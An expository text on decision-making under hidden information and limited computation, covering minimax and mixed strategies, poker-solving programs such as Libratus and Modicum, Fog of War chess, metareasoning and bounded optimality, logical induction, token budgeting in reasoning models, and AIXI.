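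In matching pennies, Max and Min each secretly place a coin heads up or tails up. Max wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. A game tree can show Max choosing first, as long as Min cannot tell the two resulting positions apart. Positions that the player to move cannot distinguish form an *information set*, and a strategy must treat all of them alike. Backward induction ignores this restriction, so it lets Min answer heads with tails and tails with heads, and values the game at −1. If the tree shows Min choosing first, the same calculation gives +1.

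The remedy, as in rock-paper-scissors, is a *mixed strategy*, in which a player chooses moves at random with fixed probabilities. If Max chooses each side half the time, the average result is 0 whatever Min does, and Min can hold Max's average to 0 in the same way.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees always meet. His *minimax theorem* states that in any finite two-player zero-sum game,

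max over *σ*₁, min over *σ*₂ of *u*(*σ*₁, *σ*₂) = min over *σ*₂, max over *σ*₁ of *u*(*σ*₁, *σ*₂),

where *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are the players' mixed strategies and *u* is Max's average payoff. Max can therefore announce the probabilities in advance and still average at least the value of the game, as long as the individual choices stay unpredictable.

The direct way to find such strategies is to list every fixed plan for each player and solve a system of linear inequalities. Even Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards, has over 10⁸⁶ such plans (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, 2017). In 1992, Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo introduced the first method whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the game, though it still needs the whole game as input.

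### Why a program cannot solve one part alone

In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) use a small game to show why solving one part of a game requires considering the rest of it. A fair coin lands heads or tails, and only Max sees the result. Max can sell the coin, which pays 0.50 for heads and −0.50 for tails, or play on. If Max plays on, Min guesses the side. Max loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong.

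Min should guess heads a quarter of the time. Playing on with heads then gives Max ¼ × (−1) + ¾ × 1 = 0.50 on average, and playing on with tails gives −0.50. Selling gives the same amounts, so Max averages 0 overall. If Min always guessed heads, Max could average 0.75 by selling heads and playing on with tails, compared with 0.25 if Min always guessed tails.

Now swap the selling prices, so that heads sells for −0.50 and tails for 0.50. Min should now guess heads three quarters of the time, although nothing has changed in the part of the game that follows Max's decision to play on. A search that starts from Min's turn cannot find the right probabilities at any depth, because they depend on the sale that Max turned down. (A later passage in the paper prints the probabilities for the original prices the wrong way round.)

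Poker programs usually begin with a *blueprint*, a rough strategy for the whole game, and then, during play, improve it for the part of the game they have reached. *Unsafe subgame solving* assumes that both players have followed the blueprint so far. Suppose that in the blueprint, Max plays on 3/4 of the time with heads and 1/2 of the time with tails. When Max plays on, the chance of heads is 0.75/(0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6, so the opponent's improved strategy always guesses heads. Max can exploit it by playing on only with tails.

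*Safe subgame solving* guarantees that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. It solves an altered game in which Max may stop just before Min guesses and collect what playing on could have earned against the blueprint. In Brown and Sandholm's example, Min's blueprint guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits 1 to Max. The payment for stopping is therefore 0 with heads and 0.50 with tails. If Min always guessed heads in the altered game, Max would stop with heads and continue with tails for a payoff of 1. To prevent this, Min needs a strategy that makes continuing worth no more to Max than stopping, whichever side the coin landed on.

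| Min's strategy | Chance of guessing heads | Max's best average |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | 1 | 0.75 |
| Safe solving | 5/8 | 0.375 |
| Safe solving that counts the sale | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Optimal | 1/4 | 0 |

The third row comes from an existing method that looks at how far Max's result from playing on falls below the payment for heads and for tails, and makes the smaller of the two gaps as large as possible. Brown and Sandholm's improvement, in the fourth row, also counts what Max gave up by not selling. Max could have sold heads for 0.50, so Min can let Max's result with heads rise by that much and concentrate on tails. Min's strategy still falls short of the optimum because the payments come from a poor blueprint. If the payments were 0.50 and −0.50, as in optimal play, Min would have to guess heads exactly a quarter of the time in the altered game.

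A program can only estimate the payoffs of optimal play, and relying on estimates weakens the guarantee. Brown and Sandholm prove that, in games without hidden moves, the resulting exploitability exceeds the lowest achievable level by at most twice the largest error in the estimates.

They tested these methods on cut-down versions of Texas hold'em, measuring exploitability in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand. In eight of nine settings, unsafe solving did better than any strictly safe method. In the ninth, it raised exploitability from 41 to 397, while the strictly safe methods lowered it to between 19 and 23 and the best method based on estimates lowered it to 9.

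The same techniques let a program work out a reply when an opponent bets an amount missing from the blueprint. Earlier programs usually treated such a bet as the nearest size in the blueprint. In a test with one missing bet size, that approach left a program exploitable by 1.465 big blinds per hand, compared with 0.119 for the best new method. Brown and Sandholm used their techniques in Libratus, which beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em over 120,000 hands in January 2017.

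### Estimates at the depth limit

Libratus always solved to the end of the game, which was too slow for the first half of a hand. In chess, depth-limited minimax avoids searching to the end by estimating the values of unfinished positions. If those values were exact, even a one-ply search would preserve minimax's guarantee. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018) show in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* that exact values are not enough when information is hidden.

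Their example is rock-paper-scissors in which a win counts double if either player chose scissors. Max's optimal strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. If Min plays the same way, each of Max's three choices has an expected value of 0. A one-ply search that uses these values cannot distinguish the optimal mixture from playing rock every time, which always loses to paper. The values assume that Min's strategy stays fixed, but Min would change it if Max did. This is also why the one-ply player in Kroer and Sandholm's poker test was vulnerable even with exact values.

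The remedy is to let Min choose among several strategies for the rest of the game when the search reaches its depth limit. Each strategy assigns different values to the unfinished positions, and Min must make the same choice at every position in an information set. In the example, Min's options are rock, paper and scissors. Always playing rock now scores −1, so the search finds the 40–40–20 mixture.

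Brown and colleagues prove that this method recovers optimal play if it offers Min every possible fixed plan and has exact values for each. In practice a few continuations are enough, because Min chooses separately in each information set. Ten continuations at each of 100 information sets give 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. To generate the continuations, a program can make the opponent's blueprint fold, call or raise more often. It can also find a strong reply to its own current solution, add that reply to the list and solve again.

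Modicum, a poker program that used both techniques, took 700 core hours to prepare. Baby Tartanian8, which won the 2016 computer poker competition, took about two million. Modicum lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 10 thousandths of a big blind per hand (margin of error 8) when it used a single value for each unfinished position. With several values, it won by 6 (margin of error 5).

An earlier program, DeepStack, instead estimated values from the probability that each player assigns to every hand the other might hold. Together with the public state of the game, these probabilities determine a value. But the estimate takes more than 2,000 numbers as input for two-player no-limit hold'em, and the program has to recompute it whenever the strategy it is solving for changes.

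Search methods that assume optimal play past the depth limit also miss chances to exploit an opponent's later mistakes. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) presents a method that can exploit such mistakes and stay robust against a rational opponent. In a small enough game, a player can get the same result by adding a hidden chance move that makes the opponent either fallible or perfect, then computing an equilibrium of the combined game.

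### Finer models that give weaker strategies

Blueprints usually come from an *abstraction*, a simplified game in which the players cannot tell certain hands apart or have fewer bets to choose from. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) show in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* that making an abstraction more detailed can produce a worse strategy.

They used Leduc hold'em, which is played with two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player receives one hidden card, and a shared card appears after the first round of betting. For each abstraction, they computed an equilibrium and measured, in thousandths of a small bet per hand, how exploitable the first player's strategy was in the full game.

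| What the player can distinguish | What the modelled opponent can distinguish | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Kings from other cards | Kings from other cards | 272.2 |
| All three ranks | All three ranks | 359.9 |
| Everything | All three ranks | 491.0 |
| No ranks | Everything | 219.3 |
| All three ranks | Everything | 55.2 |

("Everything" includes the rank of the shared card. In the other cases, a player sees only whether it matches the hidden one.)

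When both players could tell queens from jacks, the resulting strategy became more exploitable. The fourth row is more surprising still, because a player who ignores the rank of their own card but prepares for a fully informed opponent is less exploitable than one who sees all three ranks and prepares for an opponent with the same limited view.

Adding a move to a model of a game can make Max's strategy worse in the real game. Suppose that move A gives Max 8 against Min's move *c* and 0 against *d*, while B gives 5 against *c* and 6 against *d*. If the model contains only B and *c*, Max plays B and will get at least 5 in the real game. If the model also contains A, Max switches to A for the 8, because Min cannot play *d* in the model. In the real game, Min can answer with *d*, leaving Max with 0.

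Waugh and colleagues prove that refining the player's own side never increases exploitability if the modelled opponent has every option and all the information available in the full game, as the last two rows illustrate. But solving a game with such an opponent is usually infeasible. Unlike lookahead pathology, the increase in exploitability from refinement doesn't require errors in an evaluation function, because each strategy is an exact solution of its simplified game.

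Many games have several equilibria, so the researchers also looked for the least exploitable equilibrium of each abstraction. For the abstraction in the second row, this lowered exploitability only to 357.7. They acknowledged that the program using the largest abstraction had, roughly speaking, won the computer poker competition each year. This is compatible with their result, because a competition tests programs against each other rather than against the opponent best able to exploit them.

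### A poker game solved almost exactly

In 2015, Bowling and colleagues announced that they had solved two-player limit hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed, without simplifying the game. It has 3.16 × 10¹⁷ possible states, fewer than checkers, but was solved eight years after checkers.

*Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, by Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, describes a faster version of *counterfactual regret minimisation*, in which two strategies play each other repeatedly. In each information set, the program tracks how much better each action would have done than the current strategy, and gives more probability to actions that would have done well. The average of the strategies over all rounds approaches an equilibrium. The necessary numbers would have taken up 262 terabytes, but compression reduced this to under 11. The computation ran on 4,800 processors for 68 days.

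The solution is approximate, so Bowling and colleagues call the game *essentially* weakly solved. Their threshold was an exploitability of one thousandth of a big blind per hand. They chose it because, at that level, the computed strategy would still have a one in twenty chance of finishing ahead of an opponent who used the best counter-strategy for 70 years, playing 200 hands an hour for 12 hours a day. The computation also proved that the dealer has an advantage.

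Strongly solving checkers would mean finding the value of every position. Games with hidden information have no well-defined strong solution, because positions after the start have no unique value. No-limit hold'em, which Libratus played, has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, compared with 3.19 × 10¹⁴ in the limit game, so computing an exact solution is infeasible.

### Assuming the worst or assuming ignorance

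A program that cannot approximate an equilibrium needs a simpler assumption about its opponent. Parker, Nau and Subrahmanian compare two in *Paranoia versus Overconfidence in Imperfect-Information Games*. A *paranoid* player assumes that the real position is the worst one compatible with what the player has seen, and that the opponent always makes the most damaging move. An *overconfident* player assumes that the opponent moves at random.

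Paranoid search is minimax when information is perfect, but it is more pessimistic than the minimax theorem requires when information is hidden. The theorem allows the opponent to know the player's probabilities, while paranoid search assumes the opponent knows which moves the player will actually choose. In matching pennies, paranoid search therefore values both heads and tails at −1 and gives the player no reason to play them with equal probability.

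By contrast, overconfidence is harmless in some games. Parker and colleagues prove that if a game has perfect information and can end only in a win or a loss, a full search that assumes random replies also plays perfectly. A won position averages exactly 1, because the player can win against every reply, and a lost position averages less than 1, so the player always prefers a winning move.

To test the two assumptions, the researchers hid some of the moves in ten-ply versions of Pearl's board-splitting game, Nau's incremental games and kalah. Overconfident players did better than paranoid ones in every setting with hidden moves except kalah games with two moves per position and 20% or 40% of moves hidden. In Kriegspiel, where players cannot see each other's pieces, overconfident search beat paranoid search at every combination of depths from one to three plies. Its average score ranged from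 +0.08 to +0.28, where +1 is a win and −1 a loss.

Paranoid search does badly in Kriegspiel because almost every information set contains some position that loses. All moves then look equally bad, and the program chooses among them at random. Direct matches probably exaggerate the advantage of overconfident search, since its paranoid opponent was playing almost randomly. Against a third program, overconfident search scored clearly better than paranoid search at one and two plies, but at three plies the difference was too small to be conclusive. Parker and colleagues also constructed small games in which paranoid search beats overconfident search and others in which it loses, so neither is better in general.

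### Fog of War chess

In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and win by capturing the opponent's king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, a program that searches for an approximate equilibrium in this game instead of assuming a perfect or random opponent.

Standard poker methods need a list of all the positions that remain possible given the players' *common knowledge*: what both players know, know that the other knows, and so on without end. Two-player hold'em has at most about 1.6 million possible combinations of hidden cards. In Fog of War chess, the list can contain 10¹⁸ positions. Obscuro avoids it as follows:

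1. It stores every position compatible with its own observations, usually no more than a million, and samples at most a few hundred.
2. It adds these to the game tree left over from its previous turn. It removes a position if the player knows that the opponent knows that the player knows it is not the real one.
3. It computes an approximate equilibrium of this tree, extends the most relevant lines, and repeats both steps until time runs out.
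4. It chooses at random among at most three of the most probable moves, and plays the single most probable one if randomising appears unsafe.

Two of these shortcuts can cause errors. Step 2 may remove a position that still affects the right decision. Obscuro also gives each unfinished position a single value from Stockfish, a chess engine that assumes both players see the whole board. The rock-paper-scissors example shows why a single value can mislead. Zhang and Sandholm suggest offering several continuations in future programs.

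Obscuro nevertheless plays very well. It scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the previous best program and won 97 of 100 completed games against people with a range of ratings. In a 20-game match against the top-ranked human, who could study the first ten games overnight, it won 16 and lost 4. If the two players were equally strong, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 1.2% of the time.

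More search time improved Obscuro's play, with diminishing returns. Obscuro scored 56.4% with 1/8 of a second per move against itself with 1/16, and 52.3% with 16 seconds against itself with 8. Limiting the random choice of moves mattered more, as Obscuro scored 70.2% against a version without the limit. But that version was not trained to exploit predictable play, so the match did not test whether the limit makes Obscuro easier to exploit. KataGo had also beaten strong opponents for years before researchers trained a program specifically to defeat it.

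## Deciding how much to compute

Doubling Obscuro's search time helped it much less at eight seconds per move than at a sixteenth of a second. If time were unlimited, it should still take the extra eight seconds. When time is limited, a player has to judge whether another calculation is worth the time it takes, and which one to do next. *Metareasoning* is reasoning about these questions.

### What a calculation is worth

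In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a rational agent should take the cost of deliberation into account. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later built a theory on this idea, whose central quantity is the *value of a computation*. In its simplest form, this is

the expected value of the best choice after the computation − the value of the best choice now − the cost of the computation.

Suppose a player rates move A at 0.50 and move B at 0.45, where 1 is a win and 0 a loss. A calculation will raise B's rating to 0.75 with probability 1/4, and otherwise lower it to 0.35. Doing the calculation takes 0.01 off the value of whichever move the player then makes. The player will switch to B in the first case and play A in the second, for an average of ¼ × 0.75 + ¾ × 0.50 = 0.5625 before subtracting the 0.01. That is 0.0625 more than playing A at once, so the calculation has a net value of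 0.0525.

Another calculation will move B's rating to 0.40 or 0.50 with equal probability. Either way the player learns something about B but has no reason to give up A, so the calculation is wasted.

In both examples, B's possible new ratings average 0.45, its current rating. A player who expects further thought to lower the rating on average should lower it now. Ben_West points out that a bookmaker who knew how the player's ratings would drift could make money betting on the change.

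*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves that a calculation never has negative value, not counting the resources it uses, because the player can always ignore the result. The proof assumes that the player knows how reliable each calculation is and adjusts for it, so it doesn't rule out lookahead pathology, in which more search makes decisions worse. A minimax program uses a backed-up value without adjusting for its reliability, even if that value is less accurate than the estimate it replaces. Language models may make a similar mistake. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) found that models that reasoned for longer sometimes abandoned correct answers.

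The most informative calculation is not always the most valuable. Suppose move A is worth exactly 0.500, B is equally likely to be worth 0.499 or 0.501, and C, a sacrifice, is worth 0.90 with probability 1/100 and 0.10 otherwise. Calculating B's exact value removes nearly all the doubt about which move is best, but gains only 0.0005 on average. Calculating C's value removes less than a tenth as much doubt but gains 0.004 on average, eight times as much. Tuisov proves that choosing calculations by the information they provide can be arbitrarily bad in this way.

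Monte Carlo tree search usually chooses which moves to sample with UCT, a rule that comes from problems in which every sampled result counts towards the total, such as choosing among slot machines. In a game, only the move finally chosen counts, so more samples of a move that is already clearly ahead may be worth very little.

### Looking one calculation ahead

The formula suggests that the player should keep calculating while some calculation has positive value, then move. But it assumes that the player will move immediately after the next calculation, so the value it gives, which Tuisov calls the *myopic* value, can be badly wrong.

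Suppose that if the first calculation moves B's rating to 0.50 rather than 0.40, a further calculation, also with a penalty of 0.01, would move it to 0.75 or 0.25 with equal probability. The further calculation is worth 0.125 − 0.01 = 0.115. The player has a one-half chance of reaching it, so the first calculation is worth ½ × 0.115 − 0.01 = 0.0475. A myopic player, who ignores the further calculation, values the first at −0.01 and stops. In chess, a sacrifice may look no better than a quiet move until the player has examined several plies, so a player who requires each ply to justify its own computation will never find it.

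The *dynamic* value of a computation avoids this error by assuming that the player will make the best use of all later calculations. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), which formalises psychological theories of how people monitor their own thinking, credits Callaway and colleagues with building this dependence on later calculations into a model of human planning in 2022.

Chess engines mostly judge whether more search is worthwhile by signs that take less computation to check. In an example from West's post, Stockfish's preferred move changes from a knight move to a bishop move after 16 rounds of search, so it keeps searching. It returns to the knight move in round 18 and stops after round 20, when its choice has stayed the same for three rounds.

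West justifies this kind of rule with a bound on the probability that unlimited further thought would reverse the player's preference:

*P*(reversal) ≤ 1 / (1 + *v*²/*R*).

Here *v* is the current difference between the two ratings, and *R* is the expected total of the squared changes still to come. The bound holds for any distribution of changes, so it is often weak. In the first example above, *v* is 0.05 and *R* is 0.03, so the bound is 92%, but the true probability is 25%. The bound also leaves out how much the player would gain from a reversal. And the player has to estimate *R*. As one of West's commenters objected, this is easier for an engine whose developers have tuned it on a huge number of games than for a person facing an unfamiliar decision.

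### The regress

Deciding which calculations are worth doing also takes calculation. If a player spends 0.06 working out that the first calculation about B is worth 0.0525, the player would have done better to move at once. A quicker method of choosing would help, but finding that method also takes time, and so does deciding how long to look for it.

Using the dynamic value makes this problem worse. The player would have to consider every sequence of calculations and every possible result, then work backwards from the last calculation to the first. This is backward induction again, on a tree of calculations instead of chess moves. According to Tuisov, solving it is generally as hard as the original search.

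*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that perfect metareasoning would often do worse than none, because a good reasoner would reach the same decision without it and with less computation. A little metareasoning can do better than either extreme. The paper cites work in which programs using myopic rules outperformed programs without metareasoning on approximate planning problems, so the rules can be useful despite their failures.

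Doing the metareasoning in advance also reduces how much the agent has to compute when it makes a decision. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes a decision problem in which the states are the agent's beliefs, the actions are computations, and each computation carries a penalty until the agent stops and acts. A designer can look for a good policy for this problem beforehand, so that the agent only has to apply it.

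In 1991 the economist Barton Lipman asked a more basic question, whether an endless series of decisions about how to decide has a best answer at all. He showed that, under certain conditions, the series has a fixed point, beyond which adding another level changes nothing. The best choice is then well defined, but a player with limited time still has to find it.

### Judging programs instead of decisions

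In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian proposed judging an agent's whole program instead of its separate decisions. They call an agent *calculatively rational* if it eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it began to think. Unbounded minimax has this property in chess, but they note that it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move.

Their alternative is *bounded optimality*, which means being the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment. In symbols, the best program is

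*l*_opt = argmax over *l* in *L*_M of *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*).

*M* is the machine, *L*_M is the set of programs it can run, *E* is a set of environments with a probability for each, and *V* is the program's average result. The average includes games lost on time, so spending too long on metareasoning lowers it. The standard can always be met, because it compares only programs that the machine can run.

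Russell and Subramanian give one example of a machine that has to sort each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose it can read addresses with three procedures, whose results are worth 0.2 after 2 seconds, 0.5 after 5 seconds and 0.7 after 7 seconds. If the next letter always arrives after 8 seconds, the best program runs only the slowest procedure and scores 0.7.

Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the first 10 seconds. The slowest procedure finishes in time for only 30% of letters, so it averages 0.21. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one gives a result worth 0.2 for half of the letters and 0.5 for another 30%, an average of 0.25. No other sequence does better, so the program isn't a bad one just because it sometimes sends a letter to the wrong bin when the slowest procedure would have had time to read it correctly.

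Strict bounded optimality depends on every detail of the machine. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define an *asymptotic* version, which ignores constant differences in speed. A program *l* is asymptotically bounded-optimal in the worst case if there are constants *k* and *n*₀ such that, for every other program *l*′ and every complexity *n* above *n*₀,

*V*\*(*l*, *kM*, *n*, *E*) ≥ *V*\*(*l*′, *M*, *n*, *E*).

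*V*\* is the program's worst result in any environment of complexity *n*, and *kM* is the same machine running *k* times faster. The program may need a faster machine to match its rivals, but the extra speed must not grow with the difficulty of the problem.

This weaker standard allows one program to handle many kinds of deadline. The program runs the best procedure for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on, and keeps the best result so far. If the deadline turns out to be *t* seconds, the runs up to and including the first one designed for at least *t* seconds take less than 4*t* seconds in total, so a machine four times faster finishes them in time. Similarly, chess programs search to one ply, then two, then three, until their time runs out.

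The obvious objection is that nobody may be able to find or recognise the best program. Russell and Subramanian consider chess on a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of those that play legal chess has the best average score under tournament rules, but they don't know which. Testing two programs against each other may show that one is better, but it can't show that nothing better exists. The designer also has limited time, so the regress returns at the design stage, although time spent there can benefit all the program's future games.

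Russell and Subramanian can answer the objection for very simple agents. If a learning method finds procedures within ε of the best ones and estimates their quality to within *q*, the resulting program is, with high probability, at most ε + 2*q* worse than the best. If ε is 0.02 and *q* is 0.01, for example, the bound is 0.04. Russell and Subramanian doubt that strict bounded optimality is attainable for much larger classes of programs.

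The standard also lacks minimax's guarantee. In their chess example, the best program is the one with the highest average score against a particular population of human grandmasters. That program might have a weakness like KataGo's that none of those grandmasters would find.

### When limits change the solution

Limited computation can change which choice is best, as well as make a player's choices less accurate. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) begins with a game in which a player sees a random odd number and can either say whether it is prime or decline to answer. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining earns $1. If computation is free, the player should always work out the answer. Once the number is so long that working it out costs more than $1, the player should decline.

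With two players, the change can be more dramatic. In Halpern and Pass's version of the *prisoner's dilemma*, both players get 3 if they both cooperate and −3 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets −5. A player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other player does.

Suppose they play ten rounds. In the last round nobody can punish a defection, so both players defect. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. By backward induction, both players therefore defect in every round and end with −30 each, although cooperating in all ten would give each player 30.

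In 1985 Abraham Neyman studied players who are *finite automata*, machines with a fixed number of internal states and so limited memory. According to Russell and Subramanian's summary, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. The players begin with random moves that each has to remember, which uses up states they would need to count down to the last round. Halpern and Pass consider these strategies too complicated to explain why people cooperate.

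In their own explanation, using memory lowers a player's payoff. Under *tit for tat*, a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. This needs no memory if players see that move at the start of each round. The best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2, but it requires counting the rounds. An earlier defection gains 2 at once and loses at least 6 in the next round.

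Halpern and Pass multiply the payoffs in round *m* by δᵐ, where δ is between 0.5 and 1, so later rounds matter less. In a game of *N* rounds (*N* > 2), two players who use tit for tat are in equilibrium if using memory lowers a player's payoff by at least 2δᴺ. With δ = 0.9, this threshold is about 0.70 for ten rounds but only 0.01 for fifty. A small reduction in payoff for using memory can therefore sustain cooperation in a long game but not in a short one.

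In the prisoner's dilemma, limiting both players' memory can leave both better off. This could not happen in a zero-sum game, where removing some of a player's strategies never raises what that player can guarantee.

A theory can explain almost any behavior if its penalties for computation can be set freely. Halpern and Pass concede that a large enough penalty on every other strategy would make any computable set of strategies an equilibrium. They suggest testing the penalty for memory separately by showing the players a counter with the number of rounds left. If people then defect more, remembering the round number probably carried a penalty.

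When computation reduces players' payoffs, a game can also end up with no equilibrium. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors a fixed choice reduces a player's payoff by 1 and a random choice reduces it by 2. A player who randomises can do better by making the fixed choice that beats the opponent's most likely move, because that choice has the smaller deduction and wins at least as often as it loses. So neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if both make fixed choices, at least one would do better by switching. The game therefore has no equilibrium, however small the extra deduction for randomising.

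Von Neumann's minimax theorem still stands, because it covers zero-sum games, and here each player's costs are a loss to that player but no gain to the other. Randomising can also still guarantee a better result than a fixed choice does. If randomising costs 1.1 instead of 2, a player who randomises equally among the three moves averages −1.1 after costs whatever the opponent does, while a fixed choice risks −2. When both players randomise, neither can gain more than 0.1 by switching, so they are close to an equilibrium even though no exact one exists. Halpern and Pass prove that games with finitely many types of player and finitely many machines to choose from have an exact equilibrium when randomising is free.

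A player can also do without perfect randomness. Halpern and Pass describe a tennis player who serves left or right according to a *pseudorandom generator*, a fixed procedure that expands a few coin tosses into a long sequence. An opponent with unlimited computation could find the pattern. The sequence is random enough if finding the pattern would take a real opponent more effort than the points are worth.

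### Probabilities for unproved consequences

In the chess example, the player gave the calculation a one-in-four chance of raising B's rating, even though the rules and the player's program already determine the result. Standard probability theory cannot assign that probability because it assumes logical omniscience.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, replace this assumption with a weaker requirement on the reasoner's probabilities, which they describe in terms of a market:

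1. For each logical statement, traders can buy or sell a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 25 cents represents a probability of 25%.
2. A slow process adds newly proved theorems to a list each day.
3. A trader follows a strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed on day *n* grows no faster than a power of *n*.
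4. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible profits grow without bound.

A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an ordinary computer program can produce one.

To see how this leads to sensible probabilities, suppose the market keeps charging 30 cents for shares in "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" for larger and larger *n*. A trader who sells one share in each statement will pay out $1 about a tenth of the time, averaging a profit of 20 cents a share. The total profit grows without limit, so the prices cannot stay at 30 cents. If no efficient method predicts the digits, the prices must approach 10 cents. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) makes the same argument for any pattern that a polynomial-time method can detect, because some trader could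 profit from the pattern if the prices never came to reflect it.

Trading strategies must respond continuously to prices because some statements refer to their own price, such as "this statement is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents". If traders could switch abruptly, buying below 50 cents and selling at or above it, no price would balance the market. A trader who has to change gradually from buying to selling will do neither at some price in between, and the market can settle there.

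A logical inductor's guarantees extend beyond the digits of π. In the limit, its probabilities are consistent with each other and with everything provable. They often reflect patterns across statements long before anyone could check the statements individually. A logical inductor also comes to estimate its own current probabilities accurately, and to give its future probabilities more weight than its present ones.

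All these guarantees concern the long run and set no limit on how long the probabilities take to become reliable, so a chess player with three minutes cannot rely on the guarantees. Garrabrant and colleagues also let the reasoner's computing power grow from day to day, and admit that their program uses its resources inefficiently. They call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A logical inductor is therefore an unbounded procedure for reasoning about limited knowledge. It provides probabilities for metareasoning, but doesn't decide which calculation to do next.

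### Language models with a limited budget

Recent experiments have tested whether *reasoning models*, language models that write out their reasoning at length before they answer, can divide limited computation sensibly. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models mathematics exams with one budget of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model produces, for all the questions. The exams showed how many points each question was worth, and the models could skip questions or answer them in any order.

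The table shows how the number of tokens a model spent on a question correlated with the question's place in the exam, its difficulty and how many points it was worth. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Questions in the exam | Later position | Difficulty | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | +0.33 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −0.38 | +0.26 | +0.04 |
| 20 | −0.48 | +0.11 | +0.11 |

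The models mostly worked through the questions in order and used fewer tokens on the later ones, almost regardless of how many points each question was worth. In ten-question exams that ran from easy to hard, they used 32% of their tokens on questions they had failed to solve even with a large separate budget. When Fan and colleagues told the models to plan their effort, the models spread it over more questions but were no better at choosing which ones to work on.

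When given 20 questions together, every model scored lower than when it got each question separately with an equal share of the budget, by an average of 5 percentage points. Some of this drop may come from the distraction of seeing many questions at once. The experiment covered five open-weight models and preview versions of two DeepSeek-V4 models, so stronger systems may do better.

Other researchers have tried to build the missing judgement into the model. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies Russell and Wefald's value of computation, under which a model should stop reasoning when no further computation has positive value. In *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* (2025), Manvi, Hong and Seyde have the model predict, as it writes, how good its answer will be and how much more computation it will take. These predictions require no extra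 runs, so the metareasoning adds little computation.

In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small model to begin each response with a single token that selects almost no reasoning, brief reasoning or long reasoning. On a standard set of mathematics problems, the average response length fell from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, and accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much saving tokens matters compared with avoiding wrong answers.

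*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) takes the opposite approach and uses more computation to decide, with an agent that explicitly considers which piece of work to do next. At the main budget settings, this agent outperformed direct control in every comparison across four benchmarks and three leading models, and it often kept improving at budgets where direct control had levelled off. It also used more of its budget, so some of its advantage may come from doing more work rather than choosing it better.

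## Unknown environments and the agent's own later decisions

A player given a screen, a few buttons and a score, but no instructions, cannot use minimax, because building a game tree requires knowing the rules. Hutter's AIXI (2000) still defines exactly what the player should do.

### Expectimax over every computable environment

At each step the agent takes an action *a* and receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation *o* and a reward *r*. It wants the largest total reward up to a last step *m*. At step *k*, AIXI takes the action *a*ₖ that achieves the first maximum in

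max over *a*ₖ, sum over *o*ₖ*r*ₖ, …, max over *a*ₘ, sum over *o*ₘ*r*ₘ of (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) × Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)),

where the last sum covers every program *q* that prints the percepts *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₘ*r*ₘ when it receives the actions *a*₁…*a*ₘ.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each *q* is a program for some fixed *universal computer*, one that can run any program, and stands for one way the world might work. Its length in bits is ℓ(*q*). Each extra bit halves the program's weight, so simpler worlds count for more. AIXI learns by excluding from the sum any program that would have printed something other than what the agent has seen. The bracket contains the reward still to come. The rest is expectimax, with a maximum at each of the agent's turns and a weighted sum over what the world might do next.

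Suppose only two programs fit everything the agent has seen, and one is three bits longer than the other. The shorter program then has 8/9 of the weight. Lever A gives a reward of 0.5 in both worlds, while lever B gives 0 in the shorter program's world and 1 in the longer one's. With one step left, B averages 0.11, so AIXI pulls A. With ten steps left, AIXI can pull B once and then keep to whichever lever is better. That plan averages 5.11, compared with 5 for pulling A every time. AIXI tries B whenever more than eight steps remain. It needs no separate rule for curiosity, because the later maxima in its formula are calculated using what the agent will have learned by then.

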